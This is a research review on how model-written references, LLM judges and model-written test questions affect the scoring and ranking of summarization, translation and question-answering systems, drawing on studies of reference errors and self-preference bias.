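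| Summary by | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |

Nine of the sixteen model averages are above the human average, one equals it and six are below. Most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between individual summaries. Raters chose one of the five human summaries as the best for about 45% of documents, compared with the 56% expected from random choice.

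These figures would justify using Claude 3.5 as a substitute writer on grounds of quality, but they would not justify using every model. Llama 3's summaries were fluent but had the lowest marks for consistency (agreement with the source), and raters picked them as the worst twice as often as the average human summary.

The human summaries in GUMSum followed careful guidelines, but many datasets have much poorer references. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that 76.9% of the references in XSum, a popular dataset of one-sentence news summaries, contained at least one word that the article did not support.

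The scraped news highlights in SummEval are another weak set, although Casola and colleagues found that learned and embedding-based metrics rated them more favorably than surface-overlap metrics did. BERTScore placed them close to the LLM summaries, and BLEURT placed them above all but one of the older systems but below every LLM. Part of the low word overlap may therefore come from the style of news highlights, which differs from that of ordinary summaries. Even so, scraped references that contain stray facts are the easiest to justify replacing.

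### How errors in a reference affect scores

Faults in a reference matter only if they change a metric's scores. Kim and colleagues tested this by damaging good translations in seven ways, such as adding typos, reversing a negation or replacing a name. They then scored the same candidates using the intact and damaged versions as references.

For five of the seven kinds of damage, at most two of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. Metrics were less robust to wrong names, which reversed up to eight pairs under chrF and one to three under XCOMET and MetricX-24, two recent learned metrics. Wrong names also occur in real references, where they made up 3% to 15% of all errors in the three sets of ratings that counted them separately.

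However, references with wrong names raised chrF scores by 43 points on average, even though replacing a correct name should make a reference less similar to a correct translation. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 make the replacements, and the rest of the wording in its versions may have been closer to the candidates. If so, the wrong names aren't the only cause of the changes in ranking.

Their check on real errors avoids this problem. English-to-German had two human references in 2024, so Kim and colleagues took the 288 segments in which raters found no error in one reference and scored that reference against the other. Its average chrF score was 59.9 where raters also found no error in the other reference, and almost eight points lower, at 52.2, where they did find errors. Some of this gap comes from the segments themselves, because a metric that doesn't use the reference also gave lower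 scores to the second group.

If every good system's score fell by the same amount, the ranking would not change, so only a test that replaces the references can show whether better references improve the ranking.

### Tests with generated references

Cui (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Scorers*, tested translation evaluation without any human reference. A language model translates the source sentence, and an embedding model compares this translation with the candidate. The similarity of the two embeddings is the candidate's score. The table gives the rank correlation between these scores and human ratings for translations into English:

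| Model that wrote the reference | Nepali | Estonian | Sinhala | Romanian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

For Romanian, it hardly mattered which model wrote the reference. For Sinhala, the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.44 depending on the model, presumably because some of these small models translate Sinhala badly. A group that uses generated references because it can't find translators is probably working in a language like Sinhala.

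Cui also compared this method with asking a model to score the candidate directly. With Gemma, the generated reference worked better in all five languages. With OpenChat and Qwen, direct scoring worked better for Estonian and Sinhala. OpenChat's direct scores for Estonian had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.23 with its generated references. Using a poor translation as a reference can therefore be worse than using no reference.

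A second experiment included GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-R1 and compared the method with established reference-free metrics. Cui reports that the generated references did better for most language pairs, but no method's correlation with human ratings reached 0.05, so their ranking means very little. For Russian, correlations were above 0.5 in the first experiment and at most 0.01 in the second. Such a large drop suggests a problem with the data or the calculation.

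Cui's main comparisons are with methods that use no reference, so they don't show how a generated reference compares with a human one. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write references from the source alone, and Vamvas and colleagues used machine translations as references. Both groups scored the same systems with generated and human references, so their experiments do show how the two compare.

In both cases, replacing the human references made surface-overlap metrics worse at ranking systems, although GPT-3.5's references helped with single sentences. Neither experiment used a model as good as those that now outrank human translators. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, which should help most where GPT-3.5 misread the source. But the machine translations in the second experiment had no marked errors, so better accuracy alone would not have prevented the worse rankings there.

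### Which systems would gain

A model-written reference might bias scores toward the model that wrote it, or toward models in general over people and older systems. Two studies have looked for similar biases in models that evaluate texts. They are evidence about references only by analogy, because the models judged texts instead of writing references.

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2024), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, studied metrics such as BARTScore, which score a summary by how probable a language model considers it. With all words weighted equally, the score is:

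score = Σₜ log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, S)

Here hₜ is the word (or piece of a word) at position t in the summary, and S is either the source article or a human reference. A model usually assigns high probability to the kind of text it would write itself, so one would expect such a metric to favor summaries written by the model that computes it.

Liu and colleagues used 20 of these evaluators, based on models from the BART, T5, GPT and Cohere families, to score summaries by the same models. Evaluators tended to score summaries by their own model higher, especially when the size and fine-tuning data also matched. The bias was stronger when S was the article than when it was a human reference. This fits the idea that a human reference makes scores depend less on the model's own output patterns, an effect that a model-written reference might not have.

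Fine-tuning data sometimes affected scores more than the type of model did. T5 evaluators fine-tuned on XSum gave higher scores to summaries by a BART model fine-tuned on XSum than to summaries by an ordinary T5 model. Some evaluators also favored longer summaries, which complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues had too few human ratings to show how much of the higher scores reflected better summaries.

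The models in that study are old, and their scoring method differs from that of a judge that reads two texts and picks one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment of the latter kind by Laurito and co-workers. Five models chose between a human description and a model-written one of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the descriptions, so Żatuchin could separate a general preference for model text from a preference for one's own:

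yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

The left side is how often model j chose model i's text over the human one. On the right, μ is the overall level, aᵢ is the general appeal of model i's text, bⱼ is model j's general tendency to choose model text, and eᵢⱼ is the residual. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is a model's extra preference for its own text.

Over 21,828 choices, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of five points, so one that large is unlikely in this setting, but it could easily have missed a preference of two or three points. The shared preference was much larger. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, while human judges did so only 36% of the time.

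Żatuchin applied the same analysis to an experiment by Tan and co-workers, in which four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or a generated one, and found a γ of 14.8 points. But a passage that a model generates also matches what the model has already learned, and that match may be why the models relied on their own passages.

By analogy, model-written references would mostly favor model-like writing in general. The analogy is weakest for surface-overlap metrics, which reward specific words, so the ROUGE-L figures from Qiu and colleagues are more informative for those. If one model wrote the references for their open-ended questions, its own answers would score almost nine ROUGE-L points higher than the average rival's, even if they were no better. The gap would probably be different for summaries, where all the systems take words from the same article.

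### Scoring without a reference

If human references are faulty and model-written ones are biased, an evaluator could use no reference at all. The 2025 WMT metrics competition is a good test of this because several entries came in versions with and without a reference. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions on 14 language pairs, with new professional translations as references.

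They measured how well each metric ordered whole systems, using a version of pairwise accuracy that allows for uncertainty. They also measured how well it ordered different translations of the same segment:

| Metric | Systems, with reference | Systems, without | Segments, with reference | Segments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER, which uses OpenAI's o3 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
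| COMET-22 and its reference-free counterpart | 0.709 | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.484 |

The reference helped in every comparison. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) also reports that the reference-based version of MetricX-25 slightly outperformed the hybrid version, which works with or without a reference.

An evaluator may not need a reference text to rank whole systems. GPT-4.1 used none and reached 0.849, the highest value. It was much weaker on single segments (0.489), where even the simple metric chrF reached 0.554. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well such simple metrics did and could not fully explain it. The segments were longer and harder than in earlier years, and there were fewer of them.

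Some of the competing translation systems had also been tuned to score well on learned metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left these systems out, COMET-22's accuracy at ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed. In the translation competition, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower. The automatic ranking combined three reference-free scores with two learned metrics that use references, so dropping references would not have solved the problem.

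In summarization, the better option depends on the dataset. Gigant and colleagues measured how well several metrics ranked systems by relevance, compared with human ratings:

| Metric | SummEval (news) | ArXiv (research papers) | GovReport (government reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, with references | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LLM judge, without references | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Both combined | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

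The combination is the safest choice when nobody knows how good the references are, although on GovReport it did worse than ROUGE-1 alone. The judge was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a current model might handle long documents better. The results for research papers and government reports each come from only 12 systems and 18 documents.

Gigant and colleagues also built a reference-free metric that takes much less compute and checks whether a summary contains the most distinctive words and phrases of its source. They then replaced more and more of the references with random sentences from the source document. ROUGE-1 was more robust to these bad references when combined with their metric.

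Kim and colleagues recommend reporting a reference-based score alongside a reference-free one, since a large gap between the two can reveal a bad reference. The gap was fairly good at identifying references that contained untranslated text or belonged to a neighboring segment. For references with wrong names, the gap between XCOMET and its reference-free counterpart did no better than chance.

Human translators wrote all of the references that helped in the WMT competition. The result therefore supports continuing to pay for human references and doesn't show that model-written ones would add anything.

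### A better reference and a representative one

Raters who prefer a model's translation are judging its quality. A good reference must also be a fair standard for other good translations, which may use quite different words.

In the flood example, system A wrote "severe flooding displaced hundreds of families", and system B wrote "hundreds fled when the river rose". Suppose that system C writes "dozens fled when the river rose", which gets the number wrong. The scores are again the number of shared words divided by six:

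| Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, by a person: "hundreds fled as the river rose" | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| Inaccurate, by a person: "dozens fled as the river rose" | 0 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| Accurate, by a model: "severe flooding displaced hundreds of residents" | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

The inaccurate human reference puts C first, although C is the only system with a mistake. Replacing it with the accurate model-written reference corrects the order of B and C, but also puts A far ahead of B, although both are accurate. With the human reference, B leads A by 4/6. The error in that reference doesn't affect the lead because it removes one matching word from each system, but the change in phrasing reverses it.

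The accurate human reference is just as unfair to A. But over a whole test set, part of that unfairness would cancel out, because people vary their openings more than the model does.

The more accurate references have not always produced the better ranking in real evaluations either, as the paraphrased German references showed. The high marks for Claude's summaries are therefore weak evidence of how well those summaries would work as references.

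Accurate references matter most when systems differ in whether they get names, numbers and other facts right. A reference with a wrong number can then give the worse system a higher score, so it is clearly worth correcting. When most systems get the facts right and differ mainly in wording, it matters more that the references cover a representative range of phrasings.

An evaluator can also repair faulty human references instead of replacing them. A model could list suspected errors, and a person could check these against the source and correct any real errors, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Letting the model make the corrections is riskier, because models can change a writer's style considerably even when told to make minimal edits.

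## Giving an LLM judge a model-written reference answer

An LLM judge can check a candidate's facts against the reference and ignore differences in wording, whereas a metric can only measure how closely the candidate resembles the reference. If the judge worked this way, a model-written reference would do no harm as long as its facts were right. But the judge may also favor candidates that resemble the reference, in which case it has the same problem as the metrics.

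In the flood example, suppose a judge receives the model-written reference "severe flooding displaced hundreds of residents". Systems A and B are both accurate, but only A is worded like the reference, and system C gets the number wrong. A judge that uses only the reference's facts rejects C and has no reason to prefer A to B. If the judge also favors similar wording, it still rejects C but prefers A to B, so the bias affects only the comparison between the two accurate answers.

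A reference can mislead a judge through its content or its style. If it contains an error, such as a wrong number or a missing step, the judge can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Even when the reference is correct, the judge can favor candidates written in the same style.

### Questions with one correct answer

LLM judges do well with a reliable answer key when the answer is a short fact. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) had three models answer 100 questions from each of three datasets. The same three models then judged every answer as true or false, with the dataset's own answer in the prompt. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the share of answers accepted by most judges was within three percentage points of the share accepted by most human annotators.

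On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the judges' acceptance rate was two to seven points lower than people's. A single reference probably covers fewer of the acceptable answers to these questions. Badshah and Sajjad didn't test judges without a reference, so their results don't show how much the references helped.

Model-written answer keys are less reliable. GPT-4 wrote the references for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. The researchers who found this corrected them by hand and added 160 business and finance questions with references by experts. Financial analysts then marked six models' answers as correct or incorrect, and LLM judges marked the same answers with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself, or with the human one. The table gives the F1 score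 of the judges' verdicts, measured against the analysts' marks:

| Judge | Could the judge answer the question? | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | No | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

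A reference that the judge wrote itself never helped much, because it contains nothing the judge didn't already know. The human reference made a large difference only on questions the judge couldn't answer. An average over all questions hides this problem if the judge can answer most of them. Judges also accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, and the gap was particularly large when they had their own reference or none.

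The analysts saw the human reference and had to treat it as correct, which gives some advantage to a judge that sees the same text. However, human references had a smaller advantage over model-written ones when the researchers used only GPT-4o references that people had checked and found correct. Most of the harm in this experiment therefore seems to come from content errors in the model-written references.

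A strong judge can sometimes notice an error in the reference. GPT-4o received a reference that swapped the definitions of two retirement products, along with an instruction that the reference was always correct. It still pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct answer. A similarity formula could not do this, and the other judges in the experiment never did.

### Open-ended tasks

Many tasks have no answer key. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, tested judges on 438 instructions of 11 kinds, from extracting facts to writing poems. They paired answers from various models with answers from Llama 3.1 405B, and four people gave a preference for each of the 1,752 pairs. Unlike the financial analysts, these annotators never saw the human-written response that the judges used as a reference.

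The table shows how many percentage points the human-written response added to each judge's agreement with the annotators:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | +8.3 | +4.2 | +8.2 |
| Extraction | +1.5 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| Classification | +5.4 | +5.6 | +2.1 |
| Open questions | +4.2 | +1.7 | −3.2 |
| Summarization | +5.7 | +2.5 | −1.1 |
| Creative and other writing | −1.0 | −0.8 | +6.2 |
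| Brainstorming | +0.1 | 0.0 | −2.8 |
| **All 11 tasks** | **+3.2** | **+1.6** | **+1.7** |

The reference helped all three judges on the first three tasks, where answers are easy to verify. On the others, it helped some judges and hurt others. Tasks average only about 160 pairs each, so a change of two or three points means little. The smallest judge, from the same Llama family, did worse overall with the human response than without it.

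Lyu and colleagues also replaced the human responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, and all the LLM judges agreed with people less. The human responses may have been more informative, since a response by another model is more likely to repeat what a judge would have written itself. The judges strongly preferred model responses when they compared them directly with human ones, so they weren't favoring the human style.

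For ROUGE and a simple embedding metric, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo's responses made better references than the human ones. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the similar grammar and style of model-written texts, which probably biases such metrics. But a bias toward model style would not by itself improve agreement with people. The candidates came from 32 models of very different quality, so an answer that resembled GPT-4 Turbo's may often have been the better one. If so, the advantage of GPT-4 Turbo's references would shrink when comparing equally good systems.

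### Weaker judges with references by a stronger model

The best case for model-written references is a judge that knows less than the model that writes them. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave references by GPT-4o to 11 weaker open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The judges chose the better of two answers in 1,385 pairs from five datasets with human preferences. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the same answer as people, averaged over both orders of presentation:

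| Prompt | Reference by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompts from earlier work | None | 72.3 and 72.5 |
| Earlier prompt with a reference | The judge itself | 73.3 |
| The same prompt | GPT-4o | 74.0 |
| Shi and colleagues' prompt | None | 73.7 |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7 |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1 |

Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts for the judge, RefEval and RefMatch. In RefEval, they tell the judge to pick the answer that follows the instruction better and to check facts against the reference. They also discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which could penalize a valid answer that covers an additional point. In RefMatch, they tell the judge to pick the answer closer to the reference, but not to count shared words if an answer fails to follow the instruction.

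RefEval was 6.8 points more accurate than the first basic prompt, but some of that gain comes from better instructions. It was 5.4 points more accurate than Shi and colleagues' own prompt without a reference. The earlier prompt did little better with GPT-4o's references than with the judge's own, so a good reference doesn't help much unless the prompt explains how to use it.

The gain nearly disappears when the judge is as capable as the model that wrote the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.8% without a reference and 87.6% with RefEval and its own references. It fell to 84.6% with RefMatch, which asks the judge to look for similarity to the reference. References by a much weaker model also did little to help a strong judge. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.2% without references, 83.4% with references by the small model Tulu 2 7B, and 85.6% with GPT-4o's.

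Correcting a reference can still help strong judges. Shi and colleagues identified 23 items in an adversarial dataset for which GPT-4o had chosen the wrong answer. One of the researchers then edited the references for those items without seeing the candidate answers. Across the full dataset, RefEval's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% with GPT-4o as the judge and from 86.7% to 88.6% with GPT-4.1.

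This is weak evidence about the size of the benefit. The dataset has 319 items, so the gains amount to about five or six changed verdicts. GPT-4o had also been wrong on all 23 items, so its results on them could hardly get worse. GPT-4.1 and two open models improved as well, which makes it more plausible that the corrections were useful. The edited references were based on GPT-4o's text, so the experiment doesn't compare human writing with model writing.

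### Better information or a shared narrow target

The 11 judges also agreed with one another more often when they had references: the average agreement between two judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that references give judges a common basis for their decisions. That basis could be better information about the task, or a narrow standard for good answers that all the judges took from the same GPT-4o text. Agreement rises in both cases, so distinguishing them requires human ratings.

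Shi and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. When two judges choose between two answers and disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Let e be the judges' average error rate and d the share of pairs on which two judges disagree. The share on which both are wrong is then:

w = e − d/2

Without references, e is 26.3% and d is 23.4%, so w is 14.6%. With references, e is 20.9% and d is 18.6%, so w is 11.6%. The same calculation for each dataset gives:

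| Dataset | Accuracy, without and with references | Agreement, without and with | Both judges wrong, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | 83.4, 86.8 | 81.0, 85.3 | 7.1, 5.9 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 67.8, 74.9 | 75.6, 77.6 | 20.0, 13.9 |
| MT-Bench | 70.9, 76.7 | 75.4, 82.4 | 16.8, 14.5 |
| InstruSum (summaries) | 71.0, 74.5 | 77.0, 79.7 | 17.5, 15.3 |
| HREF (five of its tasks) | 75.4, 82.7 | 74.2, 81.8 | 11.7, 8.2 |

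Better information is a more likely explanation for most of the increase in agreement than references drawing the judges toward the same wrong choices. If the references had mainly done that, shared errors should have become more common, but they became rarer on all five datasets. The references made errors rarer without making them more alike on average. When one judge was wrong, a second judge was also wrong about 55% of the time, both with and without references, although on MT-Bench this figure rose from 58% to 62%.

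However, the datasets consist mostly of pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Shi and colleagues used only the InstruSum pairs on which all annotators agreed and left out ties from MT-Bench. They also dropped brainstorming and open questions from HREF, partly because judgments on those tasks are more subjective. Few pairs are therefore like systems A and B in the flood example.

People would be split on such pairs, while judges given the same model-written reference might all choose A. Agreement between the judges would rise, but their measured accuracy would be unaffected because the dataset would contain no such pairs. In a real evaluation of similar systems, these pairs could decide the ranking.

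Using references from several models doesn't seem to improve accuracy much. In one test, judges made separate decisions, each with a reference written by a different leading model, and then took a vote. Their average accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. The extra references may have shared most of their content and style with the first, or the remaining errors may have had little to do with the references.

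### Changing the style but not the content

None of these studies measures the effect of style directly, because none reworded a reference in a different style while keeping its content fixed. In the finance study, people did the reverse, inserting errors into the expert references while trying to preserve the style, and judges then rejected many correct answers. These references did more harm than references taken at random from other questions, which shows that a reference's content affects judges' verdicts.

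Comparing human references with checked GPT-4o references comes closer, because both are correct and their styles probably differ. But they may also differ in which steps they explain. The questions have clear right answers too, so a judge has less reason to rely on style because it can check a number.

The adversarial part of LLMBar offers some indirect evidence on whether judges use references mostly as a model of style. Its worse answers depart from the instruction but have attractive surface features, such as an engaging tone or better formatting. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points when judges had GPT-4o's references. If they had mostly used the references as a model of style, one might expect them to choose the polished answers more often. But a reference that follows the instruction makes it easy to spot an answer that doesn't, so this result doesn't show how judges choose between two answers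 that both follow it.

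## What happens when a model writes the test questions or source texts

A model can also bias an evaluation by writing the test inputs. If a model had written the newspaper report in the bridge example, it might have written a simpler story than a journalist would, or used many of its own stock phrases. A simpler story would probably raise every system's score, while the stock phrases could raise that model's score more than its rivals' scores.

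### Models that take their own translation tests

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues tested this with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 source texts in each of four languages that models handle less well: Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. The prompts specified a topic, style and length for each text to encourage variety. Each model then translated all the texts into English.

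Xu and colleagues ranked the three translations of each text, with 1 as the best rank. A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on its rivals' tests:

bias(i) = θ(i, i) − mean over o ≠ i of θ(i, o)

Here θ(i, o) is the average rank of model i on the test that model o wrote. A negative value means the model does better on its own test. The table shows the average ranks when the model that wrote a test also judged the translations. These ranks are mostly well below 2 because tied translations share a rank.

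| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Every model came first on its own test. Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own test and 1.673 on the other two, where it came last, so its self-bias is 1.123 − 1.673, or −0.55.

These figures combine two effects, since a model may write texts that suit it and may also favor its own translations. To isolate the effect of writing the test, Xu and colleagues scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a learned metric that uses no reference. To isolate the effect of judging, they had the models judge translations of human-written texts from a standard test set:

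| The model's role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes the texts and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the source texts gave each model a smaller advantage than judging did. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models had more self-bias when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the texts. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 had even more self-bias when they only judged, scoring translations of human-written texts. Only Claude's figures suggest that one bias adds to the other, though the comparison is rough because the source texts differ.

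The experiment doesn't show how model-written references affect evaluation, because none of the scoring methods used a reference. Xu and colleagues also had no human ratings of these translations, so they treated a model's rank on the other models' tests as its true rank. If the tests by Gemini and GPT-4.1 were unfair to Claude, Claude's self-bias would look larger than it is.

### How uniform texts might help their writer

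Xu and colleagues suspect that a model does well on its own test because its texts are alike. They measured this similarity with chrF, which compares sequences of characters. Their version, chrF@K, averages a text's chrF scores against the K most similar texts by a given model. They set K to 5 and averaged the results over all of a model's texts. The texts covered many topics, so high similarity within one model's set suggests repeated phrasing.

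In Bemba, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, by 3.4 points for Gemini, 5.8 for GPT-4.1 and 2.4 for Claude. When the models wrote in English, the differences were smaller, at 1.1, 2.6 and 0.2 points respectively.

The models also used a less varied vocabulary in Bemba and Aymara than human writers did, the opposite of what recent studies of English have found. Some texts got stuck in a loop, with sequences of four words repeated at least ten times in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeats a single word more than 50 times, and Gemini translated the whole run as "various other activities".

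Such repairs can explain only a little of Gemini's advantage. Gemini kept the repetition in 81% of its translations of its looping Bemba texts, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Claude. Fewer than a quarter of its texts looped, so this difference affects at most about 3% of the test.

A better test of the explanation is to vary how similar the texts are. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 that were most like its other texts, the 50 that were least like them, and 50 at random. MetricX-QE scored the translations from Bemba and Aymara:

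| Texts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Least alike | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

Self-bias was weakest with the most varied texts for all three models, and Claude's disappeared. This supports the explanation, although texts that resemble many others may also be shorter or simpler, and the experiment doesn't separate these traits. Compared with a random selection, filtering for the most varied texts removed only about a fifth of the bias for Gemini and GPT-4.1. When the models also judged the translations, choosing the least similar texts instead of the most similar ones made no significant difference for GPT-4.1 (−0.265 against −0.280).

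The bias was much weaker in languages that the models write well. With English source texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no model's self-bias was stronger than −0.15. The models also wrote and judged chatbot questions. In English and Korean, the self-bias of Gemini and Claude on this task was close to zero, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.21 in both languages, nearly the same as its −0.22 in Bemba.

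A test can also appear unbiased because it is too easy to reveal bias. For Chinese-to-English translation, the models gave nearly all translations close to full marks. Each model still gave itself the highest average score on its own test, but the margin was less than 0.05 on a six-point scale.

Asking a model for a reference can also change the test input. When a model had to write an English reference along with each source text, the source texts became easier to translate. MetricX-QE's error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73 for Gemini's Bemba texts, and by smaller amounts for the other models. Xu and colleagues think that models avoid writing what they can't translate. It may also be that fewer texts got stuck in loops, since Gemini had that problem most often and its score fell the most. Asking for source texts alone did not remove the self-bias.

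### Recreating two reading tests

Current models can write fluent English questions, but these may be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA's questions are about what follows from a negated statement, and DROP's require counting, comparing or calculating. Both tests also include edited versions of passages or questions to check whether a model can follow a small change in meaning.

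Gill and colleagues got few valid questions when they gave a model instructions written for human crowd workers. They eventually had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of automatic checks. One of the researchers then judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid.

Sixteen other experts, all language-processing researchers, compared generated and human-written items and chose the one that followed the guidelines better. For CondaQA edits that reword a negation, they preferred the generated version in 32.3% of cases and the human one in 19.3%, and judged the rest ties. They also slightly preferred the generated questions for both CondaQA and DROP. They preferred the human versions only for edits to DROP questions, by 34.4% to 18.8%.

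Five models then answered the valid questions. The figures are accuracy for CondaQA and word-overlap F1 for DROP:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

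All five models did better on the generated questions. Their ranking on DROP stayed the same, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last to first, and tau between the two rankings is −0.2. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human ones, even if the only aim is to compare models.

I think the evidence on rankings is weaker than that conclusion suggests. There were only 59 generated CondaQA questions, so the gap between first and last place is about five questions. The order also changed on a stricter measure, which requires correct answers for all four versions of a passage. Llama 3.3 fell from first place (51.2%) to last (36.4%), but there were only 44 generated sets.

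The DROP questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote may be of ordinary difficulty for DROP, even though they were easier than the human-written sample, which was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 84.8 on the generated questions and 61.7 on the human-written sample, but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test.

### Simplicity or uniformity?

On the generated questions, GPT-4 Turbo gained 22.5 points on DROP, slightly less than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and 3.0 points on CondaQA, less than three of the other four models. Simpler questions should raise every model's score, but GPT-4 Turbo should have gained the most if the questions also had its habits.

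Simplicity therefore fits these results better, though Gill and colleagues did not measure how varied the questions were. The generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words, and the human ones 27. The selection process may also have made the generated questions easier, because Gill and colleagues kept one only if at least two of three people gave the same answer. This removes ambiguous questions, but probably some hard ones too.

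Longer queries aren't necessarily harder, however. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) compared 51 real search queries with 31 written by GPT-4 or a small T5 model. GPT-4's queries were almost twice as long as the real ones, but search systems scored higher on the model-written queries. The ranking of 31 systems changed little (tau of 0.82). Experts had first discarded about two thirds of the model-written queries, so the result may not hold for unfiltered ones.

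The 2024 study found no clear advantage for search systems built on the model that wrote the queries. The same lead author later reached a different conclusion from the same collection. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, report that GPT-4's queries and relevance judgments both favor GPT-based systems. Their statistical model supports the claim about judgments on one of two measures. It has no term for whether GPT-4's queries help GPT-based systems, so the claim about queries depends on scatter plots.

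Other comparisons also find that model-written tests change scores more than rankings, but the tests aren't always easier. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports that models graded human-made examples less accurately than synthetic ones, but their results on the two sets correlated at 0.89. In *YourBench* (2025), a model-written version of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, was harder than the original. Eight models ranked in the same order on both versions when their scores were averaged over seven subjects. For individual subjects, the correlation between the two versions was only 0.38, so someone choosing a model for one subject could pick a different one depending on the version used.

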